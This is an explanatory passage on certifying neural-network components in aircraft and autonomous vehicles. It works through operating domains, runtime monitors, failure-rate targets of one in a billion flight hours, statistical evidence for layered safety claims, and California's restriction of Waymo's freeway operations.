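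Some aviation software can meet a demand for completeness. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) used neural networks to compress the tables of a simplified collision-avoidance system, which tell a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. They compared each network with every entry in its table and stored the entries it got wrong, at most 3%, in a small extra table that the system checks first. The combined system is correct at every point of the original grid. This was possible because the full tables already gave the right answer for every input, and nobody can write such a table for camera images. Christensen and colleagues also say that statistical testing alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test covers such a large range of inputs.

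The applicant also has to say whether the operating domain it declares is the network's or the whole aircraft's. The perception network was designed for clear mornings, so rain is outside its domain, but the aircraft is meant to handle rain by stopping. A sensible application would therefore declare a narrow domain for the network and a wider one for the aircraft, and would rely on the monitor in conditions that only the wider domain covers. Dario and colleagues distinguish monitors that check operating conditions from those that check for unfamiliar inputs and those that check for signs of the model's own errors. The autoencoder checks for unfamiliar inputs. A visibility gauge beside the runway would add a check on operating conditions, and it would be much easier to explain to an authority than the autoencoder.

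After approval, the authority expects the operator to notice when conditions change. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect drifting data, declining performance and unexpected behaviour in service. A conformal bound can't provide this detection. Approval also doesn't automatically extend to a changed system. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA requires an impact analysis if the applicant changes the computer that runs the model. A system whose threshold adjusts itself after every missed fault might count as still learning, and the draft standard excludes systems that are still learning.

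### One in a billion per flight hour

Under the authorities' guidance for large airliners, catastrophic failures should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, hazardous failures once in ten million, and major failures once in 100,000. In Europe, it is also required that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

An aircraft that flies for two hours and taxis once before and once after the flight makes one taxi run per flight hour. If every run had a perception fault, a 5% miss bound would allow a risk of 0.05 per flight hour, which is 50 million times the target for catastrophic failures. A 10% bound would allow 100 million times the target. Leaving a runway at 5 metres per second would probably not kill anyone, but the risk allowed by the 5% bound is still 5,000 times the target for major failures.

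More calibration runs can't close this gap. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical route to certification, notes that developers can calculate in advance how many samples they need to certify a failure rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives about 2.3 billion billion. For a system that never fails in testing, the direct calculation gives 4.6 billion, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each making ten taxi runs a day, about 1,260 years to complete.

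Engineers reach such targets by making several smaller claims and multiplying their probabilities. Each factor is the probability that one more thing goes wrong, given that everything before it already has, as in the product of fault probability and miss rate. The values in this table are invented to show the scale of the problem.

| What has to go wrong | Assumed probability | Risk per flight hour so far | Evidence for 95% confidence |
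|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses a fault | 5% | 5 × 10⁻² | 59 faults, all caught |
| The run has a fault at all | 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | About 3,000 runs without a fault |
| A second monitor misses it too | 5% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 59 faults that the first monitor missed, all caught |
| A sensor at the runway's edge fails to trigger the brakes in time | 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | About 3,000 successful stops after both monitors missed |
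| Leaving the runway is catastrophic | 1 in 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Accident records and a survey of the ground beside the runway |

The product meets the target, but the last column shows how difficult it would be to defend. At one fault per 1,000 runs, collecting the 59 faults in the first row takes about 59,000 runs. Faults that the first monitor misses are 20 times rarer, so the third row takes about 1.2 million runs. The fourth row takes about 1.2 billion, which is hardly better than testing the whole system directly.

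The applicant can avoid most of this by testing each layer separately and arguing that the layers fail for unrelated reasons. A test team could stage 3,000 approaches to the runway's edge in a few weeks. But these separate tests don't show that the layers fail independently, so the applicant has to argue that from the design. Two autoencoders trained on the same clear mornings would not qualify as independent. *GURU* describes the same problem in nuclear power plants, where identical copies of a program share its faults, so engineers use different designs.

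A small weakness shared by two monitors can remove much of the benefit of adding the second. If two monitors each miss 5% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.25%. But if 1% of faults come from something that defeats both, such as a smear on a shared lens, together they miss about 1.2%. The second monitor then reduces missed faults by a factor of about four instead of 20.

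Extra monitors can't reduce some risks. If the brakes fail to stop the aircraft on the runway in one of every 1,000 attempts after a fault, this adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million, to the risk per flight hour. The edge sensor can't reduce that figure because it relies on the same brakes. Even if only a tenth of these cases were catastrophic, the catastrophic risk would be 100 times the target.

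The low fault probability also needs explaining. In the simulated context, about one run in three had a disturbance, so a rate of one in 1,000 would require a much better network or a rule against taxiing in bad weather. Combining factors also lowers the overall confidence. If four factors each have 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all four are right is only 80%.

### Restricting a context after deployment

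Road vehicle standards also require more than a low failure rate. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example because a sensor can't cope with glare. UL 4600 requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to provide a safety case, but doesn't prescribe one technical solution. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour that results from inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors, according to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires manufacturers to keep monitoring safety after the sale, according to All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles* (2025).

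Regulators can also limit where a vehicle may drive. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's rules for autonomous vehicles, describes a rule that bars driverless heavy trucks from local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except on the way to their operating domain.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, narrowing the domain in which they were already deployed. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that several of the cars had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that the cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

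In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But that figure is an average over all those miles, and freeway construction closures presumably make up a tiny share of them. The cars could handle every closure badly without changing the average much. The bar applied only to freeways, so the cars could still drive on city streets.

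Fortune's account describes what the cars did but not why, so the cause may not have been perception. A car might detect every cone and patrol car correctly and still plan a route around them. A calibrated perception monitor would not raise an alarm in that case. The fallback controller would help only if its engineers had excluded closed lanes from the allowed states and the car had somewhere safe to stop on a freeway.
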